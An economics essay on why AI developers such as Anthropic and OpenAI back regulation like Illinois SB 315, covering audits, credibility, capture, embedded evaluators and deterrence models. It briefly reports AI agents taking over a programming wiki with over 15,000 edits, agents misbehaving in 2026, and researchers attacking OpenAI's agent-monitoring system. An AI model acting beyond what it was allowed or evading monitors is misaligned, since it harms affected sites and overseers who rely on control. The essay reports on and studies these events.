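# Regulation as a source of customer trust for AI companies

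## Why would a company ask to be regulated?

AI developers sell their models largely on promises that customers can do little to check. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, tell customers that they protect data, defend their systems against attackers and test new models for dangerous abilities. A law that requires outside checks can make these promises easier to believe, which gives a developer a business reason to want one. The same law can also burden the developer's competitors or end up suiting the companies it covers. Economists have studied both effects in other industries for more than half a century.

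In May 2026 the Illinois legislature passed Senate Bill 315, which requires the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check, among other things, whether they follow their own safety policies. OpenAI and Anthropic will both have to pay for these audits, but both supported the bill throughout, as Schweikert reported in *Illinois Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Accountability Bill* (2026), and an Anthropic official praised its "enforceable accountability".

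Trade associations for the wider technology industry opposed the bill. In a letter to the governor, *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) warned of "process for process's sake", because nobody had yet settled who may audit an AI company or by what standard. Bos (2026), in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, testified for the trade group NetChoice that the audits would be "theater". But two of the companies that will bear the cost wanted the law, and the governor signed it on 6 July.

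Illinois was the third American state to legislate on "frontier" models, meaning the most capable general-purpose ones. These are the main laws in force or on their way:

- California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework (a policy on how they assess and limit severe risks) and to report serious incidents.
- New York's RAISE Act, enacted in December 2025, imposes similar duties but allows only 72 hours for an incident report, against California's 15 days.
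- Illinois SB 315 adds the annual independent audit, starting in 2028.
- The European Union's AI Act is much broader: it regulates many uses of AI according to their risk, and also obliges the makers of general-purpose models to document them and, for the most powerful, to manage severe risks.

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) explains that the three state laws put their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from transparency to verification. That move matters here because a company that only publishes a policy is still asking customers to trust it.

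### Three commercial motives and a sincere one

The motive most relevant to customers is credibility, because they have more reason to believe a promise if somebody enforces it. Anthropic, in a statement reported by the trade magazine Government Technology, described SB 315 as taking practices that leading developers "already follow voluntarily" and making them a baseline for all. A company that already pays for safety work gets little commercial return on it while outsiders cannot tell whether the work happens, and an audit might change that. The company could hire an auditor without any law, but customers know it could also dismiss that auditor after a bad report.

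A law that covers every large developer doesn't set any of them apart from the others. If the added credibility increases their sales, it does so mostly by enlarging the market. For example, a bank that trusted no AI supplier may start to buy from one. A developer that wanted only to stand out from its rivals would do better with a strict check that it alone accepted.

Predictability is another motive, and probably an underrated one. A company planning next year's models wants to know what the rules will be, and would rather follow one national set of rules than fifty state ones. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a June 2026 proposal for a federal law, recommends "reverse federalism", in which states work out common rules and Congress then adopts them for the whole country. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a note by the law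 firm Crowell & Moring, advised developers that the three state laws are similar enough for a single compliance programme. On the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, OpenAI published a governance framework designed to fit all three.

The motive grew stronger within weeks. On 12 June the federal government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, and later that month it pressed OpenAI to limit a launch to about 20 approved partners. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) relayed a Politico report that executives found this improvised oversight worse than anything the previous administration had proposed. Paul Lekas, of an association representing leading AI companies, spoke of "a real need for a formal process". These events help explain the later requests for a federal law, but they came after the Illinois vote and so cannot explain why the two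 companies backed that bill in May.

Critics suspect that a company asking to be regulated wants an advantage over its rivals. Many costs of obeying a rule are fixed, meaning that they are no lower for a smaller company. If audits and paperwork cost $5 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and 0.01% for one that takes in $50 billion. Bos made this argument against SB 315, writing that startups suffer from burdens that "large incumbents can more easily absorb".

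This objection is rather weak against this particular law, because the audit duty begins only at $500 million in revenue, though smaller frontier developers must still publish transparency reports and report incidents. Any advantage would instead be over companies approaching the threshold, or over large rivals with looser practices. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, a September 2026 report in The Next Web, put the suspicion more sharply, saying that companies that ask for regulation usually want it "in a particular way" and that OpenAI's list consisted of things a well-resourced frontier developer already does.

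That observation is correct, I think, as far as it goes, but it fits the credibility motive equally well.

A rule that requires what a company already does is easy for the company to follow, and it also gives customers a reason to believe that the company does it. An observer can't tell from the company's support for such a rule which of these effects it had in mind.

A company may also ask to be regulated because it is concerned about harm. In a June interview with ABC News, published as *Anthropic CEO calls for stronger regulation of AI* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for government intervention to reduce public risks. On 30 November, he shared an essay calling for significant federal rules. Anthropic's shares soared the same day, as Nitzberg reported in *Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations* (2026), though the timing does not show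 that the essay moved the price. Companies with sincere concerns also have a competitive reason to want regulation. A developer that slows down to test a model may lose business to one that does not, and a law that binds both removes that disadvantage.

A company can have all four motives at once. A restaurant owner who asks the city to start hygiene inspections may dread poisoning someone, want nervous diners to come back, prefer a known checklist to surprise closures, and know that the dirtier restaurant across the street would need a new kitchen. The request looks the same whichever motive is behind it. You can tell the motives apart only when a proposal serves one and hurts another. Fortune (2026) reported, for instance, that in April 2026 OpenAI backed a different Illinois bill, which would limit developers' liability for mass deaths and other extreme harms, while Anthropic opposed it.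 Liability makes a broken promise expensive, so a company interested purely in credibility would have little reason to want less of it.

### What the seller knows and the buyer does not

The credibility motive depends on a company knowing more about its product than its customers do. George Akerlof's 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"* (American slang for bad cars) describes the classic case, in which the seller of a used car knows its faults but the buyer does not.

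Suppose half the cars for sale are good and half are lemons. A good car is worth $10,000 to a buyer and $8,000 to its owner. A lemon is worth $4,000 to a buyer and $3,000 to its owner. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay no more than the average value, $7,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so the good cars leave the market. Buyers realize that only lemons remain and will then pay at most $4,000. Buyers and sellers lose the $2,000 gain they could have shared on each good car.

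The collapse is not inevitable. With these numbers, good cars stay on the market as long as they make up at least two-thirds of the supply, because the average value then reaches $8,000. Akerlof also discussed ways markets repair themselves, including guarantees, brand names and licensing, so regulation is one of several remedies.

AI sales have not collapsed, so a milder outcome seems more plausible, in which sellers spend too little on the parts of quality that buyers cannot see and cautious buyers keep their most sensitive work away from the product.

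How much a buyer can see depends on the feature. A shopper can judge the colour of a shirt before paying, and a diner can judge a meal after eating it. With some products even use does not settle the matter. A mechanic replaces a part, the car runs well, and the driver never finds out whether the old part was faulty. Michael Darby and Edi Karni named such products credence goods in 1973. An AI service mixes all of these. Its customers can read the price, and they soon learn whether the answers are useful, but they take a good deal on trust:

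- How the company uses data. A law firm that pastes a client's contract into a chatbot cannot see whether the provider stores the text, lets staff read it or trains the next model on it.
- How the model behaves under attack. An assistant that reads email may meet a message with hidden instructions to forward confidential files. A buyer can try out known attacks, but not the ones that nobody has invented yet.
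- Whether the service stays available. An outage is obvious when it comes, but by then the buyer has built its own work on the service. The export controls of June 2026 showed that a model can also vanish for political reasons.
- Whether the company follows its safety policy. The policy may be too vague for anyone to tell. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) gives the example of a promise that a developer "may also solicit external expert input", which no auditor could ever find broken.

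The Illinois audit mostly covers the safety policy, which concerns catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. A hospital worried about patient records, or a shop worried about outages, will learn little from the auditor's report. This limits how much customer trust a frontier safety law can create, however well the state enforces it.

### Commitment, capture and moats

A credible commitment is a promise that others believe because the promiser would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. A builder who could save $3,000 by using cheap pipes has a reason to cheat. Suppose the builder first leaves $10,000 with a third party, who will give it to the homeowner if an inspector finds cheap pipes. The builder then no longer has a reason to cheat, as long as the inspector is likely to check and the builder cannot take the deposit back at will.

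By this standard, the fines in SB 315 are small. According to Levi and colleagues, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company that must hire an auditor, with revenue of $500 million, these are 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue. If the law does make companies' promises believable, the main reason must be something other than the fines, presumably the customers a company would lose if a published audit found that it had broken its word.

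Regulatory capture means steering rules or regulators towards the interests of the regulated companies and away from the public's. In one example from professional licensing, a North Carolina dental board made up mostly of practising dentists told beauty salons to stop whitening teeth, a service dentists also sold. In 2015 the US Supreme Court refused to exempt the board from competition law.

Regulatory capture is hard to tell apart from ordinary consultation. Schweikert reported that Illinois lawmakers amended SB 315 to meet concerns from Anthropic, a safety nonprofit, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency agency. The changes clarified who may audit, what an audit should include and how to protect company secrets. A developer may well be the party that knows where a draft would not work, so its influence on the text is weak evidence of capture. Industry influence can also make a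 rule too weak. New York's bill once contained an audit duty like the one in Illinois, and the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights noted that it disappeared after months of negotiation under heavy industry influence. Some people who want more regulation share the concern about capture. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, rejected the view that AI needs no rules but warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

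In business, a moat is a lasting barrier that protects a company from competitors. Many cities once capped the number of taxi licences, so for decades a driver starting a cab business had to buy or rent one from an existing holder. The caps may have begun as a way to keep order on the streets, but they made existing licences very valuable, and licence owners fought to keep the caps. A rule that legislators wrote in good faith can therefore protect incumbents as a side effect, even without capture.

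### Whose trust is at stake

Trust in AI companies can mean the trust of different groups. Business buyers have staff who vet suppliers, and they can demand documents or buy elsewhere. Members of the public mostly cannot examine a supplier, and they express distrust through votes, complaints and decisions about whether to use a product. Governments are also customers, but they can forbid a sale as well.

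These groups can judge the same company differently. In June 2026 many customers wanted the Anthropic models that the federal government had restricted. A company might also satisfy a regulator but fail a bank's security review, because the bank checks different things. Buyers matter most here because the commercial case for oversight depends on them. If outside checks on a supplier don't lead buyers to pay more, buy sooner or hand over more sensitive work, credibility gives a company little business reason to ask for regulation.

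## Why do AI companies' own promises fall short?

A company can make a sincere promise and later break it because the cost of keeping it has risen. Economists call this time inconsistency. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the standard account in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), with a flood plain as one of their examples. A government does not want people to build houses there, so it announces that it will never pay for dams to protect them. But people expect that once the houses are built, the government will pay for dams rather than let a town flood. So they build the houses, and the government builds the dams, even though its announcement may well have been sincere.

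An AI developer might promise to test every new model for three months before release. While no rival is close, the wait might cost $50 million in delayed sales, which the company is willing to pay. If a rival then releases a better model, the same wait might cost $2 billion, because customers who switch may never return. The promise therefore becomes harder to keep as rivals catch up. In an open letter reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, employees of leading AI companies warned that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally.

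### When reputation is enough

Companies keep many promises that no court enforces, because customers would leave if they didn't. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler worked out when the fear of losing customers is enough in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981). A seller that secretly cuts quality saves money now but loses the profit on future sales once buyers find out. Those sales have to be profitable for this to deter the seller, so the price must include a premium above the cost of doing the job properly. Carl Shapiro added in 1983 that this premium is a return on the seller's earlier investment in offering good quality at a low price until buyers trusted it.

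A small extension of their reasoning covers breaches that buyers may never notice. The seller gains the saving for sure, and risks losing all its future premiums with some probability. Honesty pays if:

yearly premium ≥ yearly saving from cheating × interest rate ÷ yearly chance of discovery

Suppose a company could save $100 a year per customer by skipping hidden safety work, and the interest rate is 10%. If customers always find out within the year, a premium of $10 over cost is enough to keep the company honest. If they find out only one time in twenty, the premium has to be $200. Customers would then have to pay $300 extra for work that costs $100, and many would refuse. Managers who think the next two years will decide who leads the industry care less about later sales. If they discount the future at 50% a year, the required premium rises from $200 to $1,000.

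AI companies have repeat customers. Subscriptions and business contracts come up for renewal, and a buyer can often switch to another supplier's model fairly easily. Reputation probably works quite well as an incentive to prevent outages and publicized data leaks.

AI companies' safety promises are especially hard to rely on, mostly because outsiders seldom see a breach. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to research on controlling very capable AI. Nobody outside the company could measure this, and customers had no way to know anything was wrong until Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the work, that the research team had never received its share. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that outside researchers discovered an episode OpenAI had kept quiet about, in which its AI agents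 took over a German programming wiki and made more than 15,000 edits.

Besides being vague, AI companies' promises are hard to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, pointed out that the companies do not make standardized safety claims that can be "cleanly verified or falsified", and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might resist human control. Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and so has an interest in better evidence, but both points are hard to dispute.

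A company may not lose many customers even when everyone sees it break a promise. A business that buys a coding assistant is no worse off than anyone else if the supplier skips a test for help with biological weapons. Klein and Leffler's buyers leave because they themselves received a bad product, but here the risk falls on the public. The premium also has to outweigh a very large potential gain. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while describing a potential market of $30 trillion.

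### The record since 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House. These included having experts attack their models before release and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Nine more companies joined later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues wrote a detailed rubric for the commitments and scored all 16 companies on their public disclosures.

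OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. On the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence. A company with that score may still guard its weights well, but customers can't tell it apart from one that does nothing. An earlier, less formal review in MIT Technology Review, published a year after the pledges, found that they had led to better testing and watermarking but not to meaningful transparency or accountability.

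The companies' own safety frameworks are more specific than the White House pledges, so it is easier to see how they have changed:

- September 2023: Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models. It made an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rogue state, in which "we could envisage a substantial loosening of these restrictions".
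- October 2024: Anthropic extended the exception to other developers. If one of them passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". Anthropic promised that it would then also press the US government to regulate.
- April 2025: OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would announce any such change and stay more protective than the rival.
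- May 2025: Anthropic narrowed its stricter security standard to leave out sophisticated insiders, about a week before it released the first model under that standard.
- February 2026: Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause on its own. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Kaplan's explanation is almost a definition of time inconsistency. It is also reasonable, because if one careful developer stops while the others carry on, the world may end up little safer, and the careful developer loses its influence over the others. But a promise that depends on what competitors do is only as strong as the practices of the least careful serious competitor, and customers know even less about that company than about their own supplier. Anthropic's own October 2024 text named government regulation as the remedy.

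A company can also try to bind itself through its structure. OpenAI gave control of its business to the board of a nonprofit, whose duty was to OpenAI's mission rather than to investors. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications". Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and only one of the four directors who had voted against him kept a seat.

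OpenAI's board said it dismissed Sam Altman because he had not been consistently candid with it, so the episode is poor evidence about any particular safety promise. It does show that a board's legal authority has little effect when staff can leave and continue the same work elsewhere. Employees also had money at stake because they were about to sell shares at a valuation of roughly $86 billion. The board had no authority over Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, whereas a law would have applied to both companies.

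### Letting outsiders in

Anthropic made its most ambitious attempt to bind itself without a law on 12 September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every frontier developer give "ongoing, employee-like access" to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company. The evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its model training and its finished products. Anthropic committed to this on its own, with immediate effect. Nolan reported that the evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish without its editorial control.

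Anthropic already published hundreds of pages on its models, but Amodei conceded that these were not enough because "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

Six days later Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting firm, as one of its evaluators. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic also admitted that nobody has yet set standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and that the system has no settled source of funding.

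Anthropic clarified the terms in October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announced that a METR team had started work. It said evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, but it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so its independence is less obvious than METR's.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's team at Anthropic has six members. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) describes the team's terms of access in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. The team has company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories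 fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, and METR may tell the public whether it finds a redaction justified.

This is a large improvement on the older terms, which let Anthropic block a review entirely or cut any part of it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under those older terms. Anthropic cut nothing, but a favourable review can't reassure readers much if the company could have suppressed an unfavourable one.

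Anthropic can still end its arrangement with METR. Karpf quoted the writer SE Gyges, who objected that METR has no authority over Anthropic "that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". Unlike a builder who has put down a deposit, Anthropic has handed over nothing that it would forfeit by dismissing the evaluators.

Concern for its reputation may discourage Anthropic from removing the six METR employees who work in its offices. A company can skip an internal test without anybody noticing, but removing the evaluators would almost certainly make the news. The arrangement therefore makes one kind of breach visible enough to damage the company's reputation. Anthropic could more easily back out gradually, for example by answering the evaluators' questions more slowly, and customers might never hear about that.

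Karpf reported that OpenAI's Altman received the proposal favourably, as did Elon Musk of SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. In October METR described a smaller exercise at OpenAI, in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organization, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found several new weaknesses. Such a test is useful, but customers can't learn from it whether a company keeps its other promises.

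### What the evaluators found

Other developers besides Anthropic have let outsiders assess them. Before Amodei's pledge, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR criticized the survey's small sample and the way its questions were framed, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was low because of other evidence, including its own tests, and would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report.

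The more important findings came on 5 November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because a company whose models improve faster has less time to test each one. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

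METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, noted that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if one includes other companies' models.

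METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) compared what Anthropic had told the public in August with what it had written privately. Brinsa (2026) sets the versions side by side in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public report, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just under two and considered that figure more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

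The public sentence left out the doubt, though nothing in it was clearly false. The omission mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR agreed that the danger from the models in question was low but thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold. Cotra went further, saying in a personal comment that it looked as if the company had (reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Readers of the August report could not have worked this out for themselves.

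Customers still cannot check most of the November assessment. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, explaining that the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a plausible safety reason, but a company would also want such cuts for commercial reasons. The assessment is an incomplete test of the new arrangement, because METR started the work a month before Amodei's pledge and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the October terms describe. METR could at least state its main conclusions freely and disclose how much they depended on hidden evidence. Customers therefore learned little from the assessment unless they trust METR.

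### A race to the top?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for acting without waiting for a law because good practice spreads, which he calls a "race to the top". His main example is hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done this, he writes, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have the same effect.

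The hiring example is more convincing than the one about customers. People who work in AI know what to ask, often have friends inside the companies, and can see more once they join. They can also hurt a company when they leave. Just before Amodei published the September essay, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly accused it and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly, and Nolan reported that several current employees backed him. But the OpenAI staff who forced Altman's return in 2023 were also AI specialists, and they used their power against the board that was supposed to restrain the company. Employees enforce the promises they care about, and because they own shares, they also have a financial stake in the company.

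Amodei admits that a company does more to raise other companies' standards if it leads the field, but that staying in the lead also makes the whole field move faster. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. According to Cotra, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after AI agents misbehaved in the summer of 2026. Companies evidently take some precautions even when these could set them back against competitors, but customers have only the companies' word for how much they slowed down.

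Karpf does not think the industry can police itself, even though he believes Amodei is sincere. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent for embedded evaluators, but those supervisors sit inside banks because the government puts them there and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators whom a company invites lack that backing. Karpf also asks who would pay them. If they earn a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees they work beside, many will eventually apply to join Anthropic. If Anthropic's funders match the salaries, the evaluators have a different reason to be lenient. He compares the likely result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001.

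The METR findings count against the strongest version of this objection. Karpf wrote in September that this kind of monitoring doesn't work without government force, but within two months METR had published an unwelcome correction to Anthropic's risk report. METR did this without taking the company's money, which answers part of the worry about pay, though not the part about evaluators who hope for a job. But the correction required little sacrifice from Anthropic. It would be a harder test if a finding required the company to hold back a profitable model while a rival was about to release one. A law could protect the evaluators' access in that situation, which Anthropic's promise cannot do.

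Voluntary checks also cover only the companies that volunteer, and those with the most to hide are unlikely to do so. Amodei seems to accept this, since he also called on governments in his September essay to require embedded evaluators at the other frontier companies.

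## How can outside enforcement make a promise believable and profitable?

Suppose a hospital wants to buy an AI service that writes up doctors' notes, and the supplier promises to protect the patients' data. The contract is worth $100,000 a year to the hospital if the supplier keeps this promise and $40,000 if it doesn't. Keeping the promise costs the supplier $15,000 a year. For simplicity, the supplier has no other costs, and the hospital can never see whether the supplier protects the data.

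Once the two have signed at a fixed price, the supplier can save $15,000 by skipping the work, without any penalty. The hospital expects this, so it offers at most $40,000. Even a supplier that intends to protect the data gets the same offer, because the hospital can't tell it apart from one that doesn't. Spending the $15,000 would have made the service worth $60,000 more, so the two miss out on a combined gain of $45,000.

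Now add an inspector whom the supplier cannot dismiss and who discovers a broken promise 30% of the time. On discovery the supplier loses an amount L, which could include a fine, damages and lost business. Breaking the promise still saves $15,000, but it now costs 0.3 × L on average. The supplier keeps its promise if:

chance of discovery × loss on discovery ≥ cost of keeping the promise

The deterrence condition here requires the penalty L to be at least $50,000. The hospital can make the same calculation, so it believes the supplier's promise and will pay up to $100,000. At that price, the supplier earns $85,000 after paying for the data protection, instead of $40,000. It gains from the inspections as long as complying with them costs less than $45,000 per contract. An honest supplier never has to pay L, however large it is.

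That last point assumes that inspectors never accuse an honest supplier. If they do so 5% of the time, keeping the promise lowers the chance of punishment by only 25 percentage points. L then has to be $60,000, and an honest supplier loses an average of $3,000 a year to false accusations. AI companies have some reason to worry about this while auditors lack settled standards.

A larger loss can make up for weak inspections, but only up to a point. If inspectors discover 3% of broken promises, L has to be $500,000, five times what the whole contract is worth to the hospital. A small supplier would probably go bankrupt before paying that much, so its loss would be limited to what it owns.

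### One rule, two suppliers

Complying with inspections also costs money. Suppose a supplier must spend $900,000 a year (an invented figure) on auditors, lawyers and record-keeping, however many customers it has. For a supplier with 100 contracts, this fixed cost comes to $9,000 per contract, well below the $45,000 gain, so the law raises its yearly profit by $3.6 million. For a supplier with ten contracts, it comes to $90,000 per contract. That supplier earned $400,000 a year without the law and would lose $50,000 a year under it, so it leaves the market.

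A supplier needs 20 contracts to break even on the law, because $900,000 divided by $45,000 is 20. A supplier with 11 to 19 contracts can still make a profit, but a smaller one than before, so it would oppose the law but stay in business. Counting only the companies that close therefore understates how many a rule has hurt.

These sums are based on the supplier keeping the whole gain by raising its price from $40,000 to $100,000. In that case the hospital gains nothing from the law, because it used to pay $40,000 for a service worth $40,000 and now pays $100,000 for one worth $100,000. The economists Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen made a similar point about charlatans in skilled professions. Berk told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2018) that "markets adjust to the presence of risk". He explained that prices fall when buyers know that some sellers are bad, and that standards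 that force those sellers out reduce competition and raise prices. Their argument is strongest where a rule only removes sellers. In the hospital example, the rule also changes what the supplier does, which creates new value.

Who gets that value depends on competition. If several large suppliers offer the same service and undercut each other until price equals cost, the hospital pays almost nothing before the law and keeps the full $40,000 of value. Under the law, it pays $24,000 to cover the data protection and the compliance cost of a supplier with 100 contracts, and keeps $76,000. The hospital gains $36,000 from the law, while the suppliers make no extra profit.

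Real markets are probably somewhere in between. If a supplier can raise its price by only half of the extra value, it gains $15,000 per contract before compliance costs, and its break-even point rises from 20 contracts to 60. If it can capture less than a quarter, it loses money on every contract even when compliance is free. So a supplier that faces tough competition has little reason to want the law just to raise its price. It might still want the law because wary customers would start to buy, or because smaller rivals would leave. Once those rivals have left, the remaining suppliers can keep more of the gain from credibility, which makes it harder to separate the desire for credibility from the desire to keep rivals out.

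### What a leading developer stands to lose

The Illinois fines, at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, are tiny for a leading developer. Anthropic took in roughly $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a CNBC report quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026). At that rate, it takes in $1 million in about eight minutes and $3 million in about 23.

With a 30% chance of discovery, a $1 million fine deters only violations that save less than $300,000, and a $3 million fine only those that save less than $900,000. Such fines may be enough to make companies file forms on time, but they wouldn't deter the violations that matter most, such as skipping three months of safety tests to save $2 billion. Deterring that would take a penalty of about $6.7 billion, while even 100 separate violations would bring fines of only $298 million.

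A large developer can be fined for failing to follow its own published safety framework, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The fines have some use because they turn a company's promise into a legal duty. But the company still writes the promise, and a more specific promise is easier to break, so a developer that fears fines may promise less.

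Customer lawsuits over broken promises would add to L, but Illinois and New York expressly rule out private lawsuits under their frontier AI laws, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini noted, and leave enforcement to the state attorney general. A customer can still write a safety promise into its contract and sue if the AI company breaks it. The customer would have to show what the breach cost it, which is easier after a data leak than after the company skips a test of whether its model can help with biological weapons.

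The remaining deterrent is lost business, which could cost far more than any fine. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion a year, so losing 1% of its sales for a year would cost it $680 million. With a 30% chance of discovery, that loss would deter violations that save up to about $200 million. Deterring the $2 billion violation would require a loss of about a tenth of yearly sales. The true share is higher, because Anthropic would no longer have to pay to serve the customers it lost.

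Customers can impose these losses only if they hear about the breach, so a law can contribute most by making discovery more likely. If a hospital's supplier has a 5% chance of being caught, L must be $300,000 to keep it honest. An audit that raises the chance to 30% cuts the necessary loss to $50,000, and losing the hospital's contract might well cost the supplier that much.

Illinois will make developers publish a "high-level summary" of each audit within 30 days of receiving it, as Crowell & Moring reported. If a serious breach gets only one vague sentence in that summary, customers are still unlikely to discover it, even though the auditor did the job properly. Even customers who discover it may stay if the breach endangered only the public.

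### Regulators have incentives too

So far the inspector has simply done the job. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, asked what happens when regulators also look after their own interests. They used evolutionary game theory, in which people don't calculate the best move but gradually copy whoever is doing better. Their game has three groups, and in their main simulations the payoffs were as follows:

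- A user gains 4 from adopting safe AI and 0 from staying away. Unsafe AI brings the user a smaller benefit or a loss, depending on how dangerous it is.
- A developer gains 4 when a user adopts its product, and spends 0.5 to make the product safe. An unsafe developer loses 1.5 if the regulator enforces the rules.
- A regulator receives 4 in funding when a user adopts AI. Enforcing the rules costs it 0.5, and punishing a developer costs another 0.5.

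Under the deterrence condition, a developer does better by being safe if 1.5 × the share of users who adopt AI × the share of regulators who enforce the rules is more than 0.5. If every user adopts AI, more than a third of regulators have to enforce the rules for safety to be the better choice.

In the basic version of the model, regulators don't enforce the rules, because they are funded whenever people use AI and save money by doing nothing. Developers then stop spending on safety. Users still adopt AI if even unsafe AI benefits them, and otherwise avoid it. Raising the penalty makes no difference, because no regulator imposes it.

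Alalawi and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, the government pays regulators a bonus for each unsafe developer they catch. If AI isn't too dangerous, this can produce a cycle. Regulators start enforcing, so developers become safe. Regulators then have nobody to catch and earn no bonuses, so they stop enforcing, and developers become unsafe again.

The other remedy, letting users see each regulator's record, worked better. Users adopted AI only if its regulator had a good record, so a regulator that didn't enforce the rules lost its funding. Enforcement therefore paid for itself, and the game could settle with safe products, active regulators and trusting users. But this depended on enforcement being cheap. When the researchers raised its cost from 0.5 to 5, more than the regulator's funding of 4, regulators stopped enforcing the rules. Careful users then avoided even AI that would have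 done them some good.

An unenforced law has little commercial value to a company that wants credibility, because buyers need to know that the auditor or agency does its work. A developer might therefore benefit from a strict regulator with a good reputation, even though dealing with a lax one would cost less.

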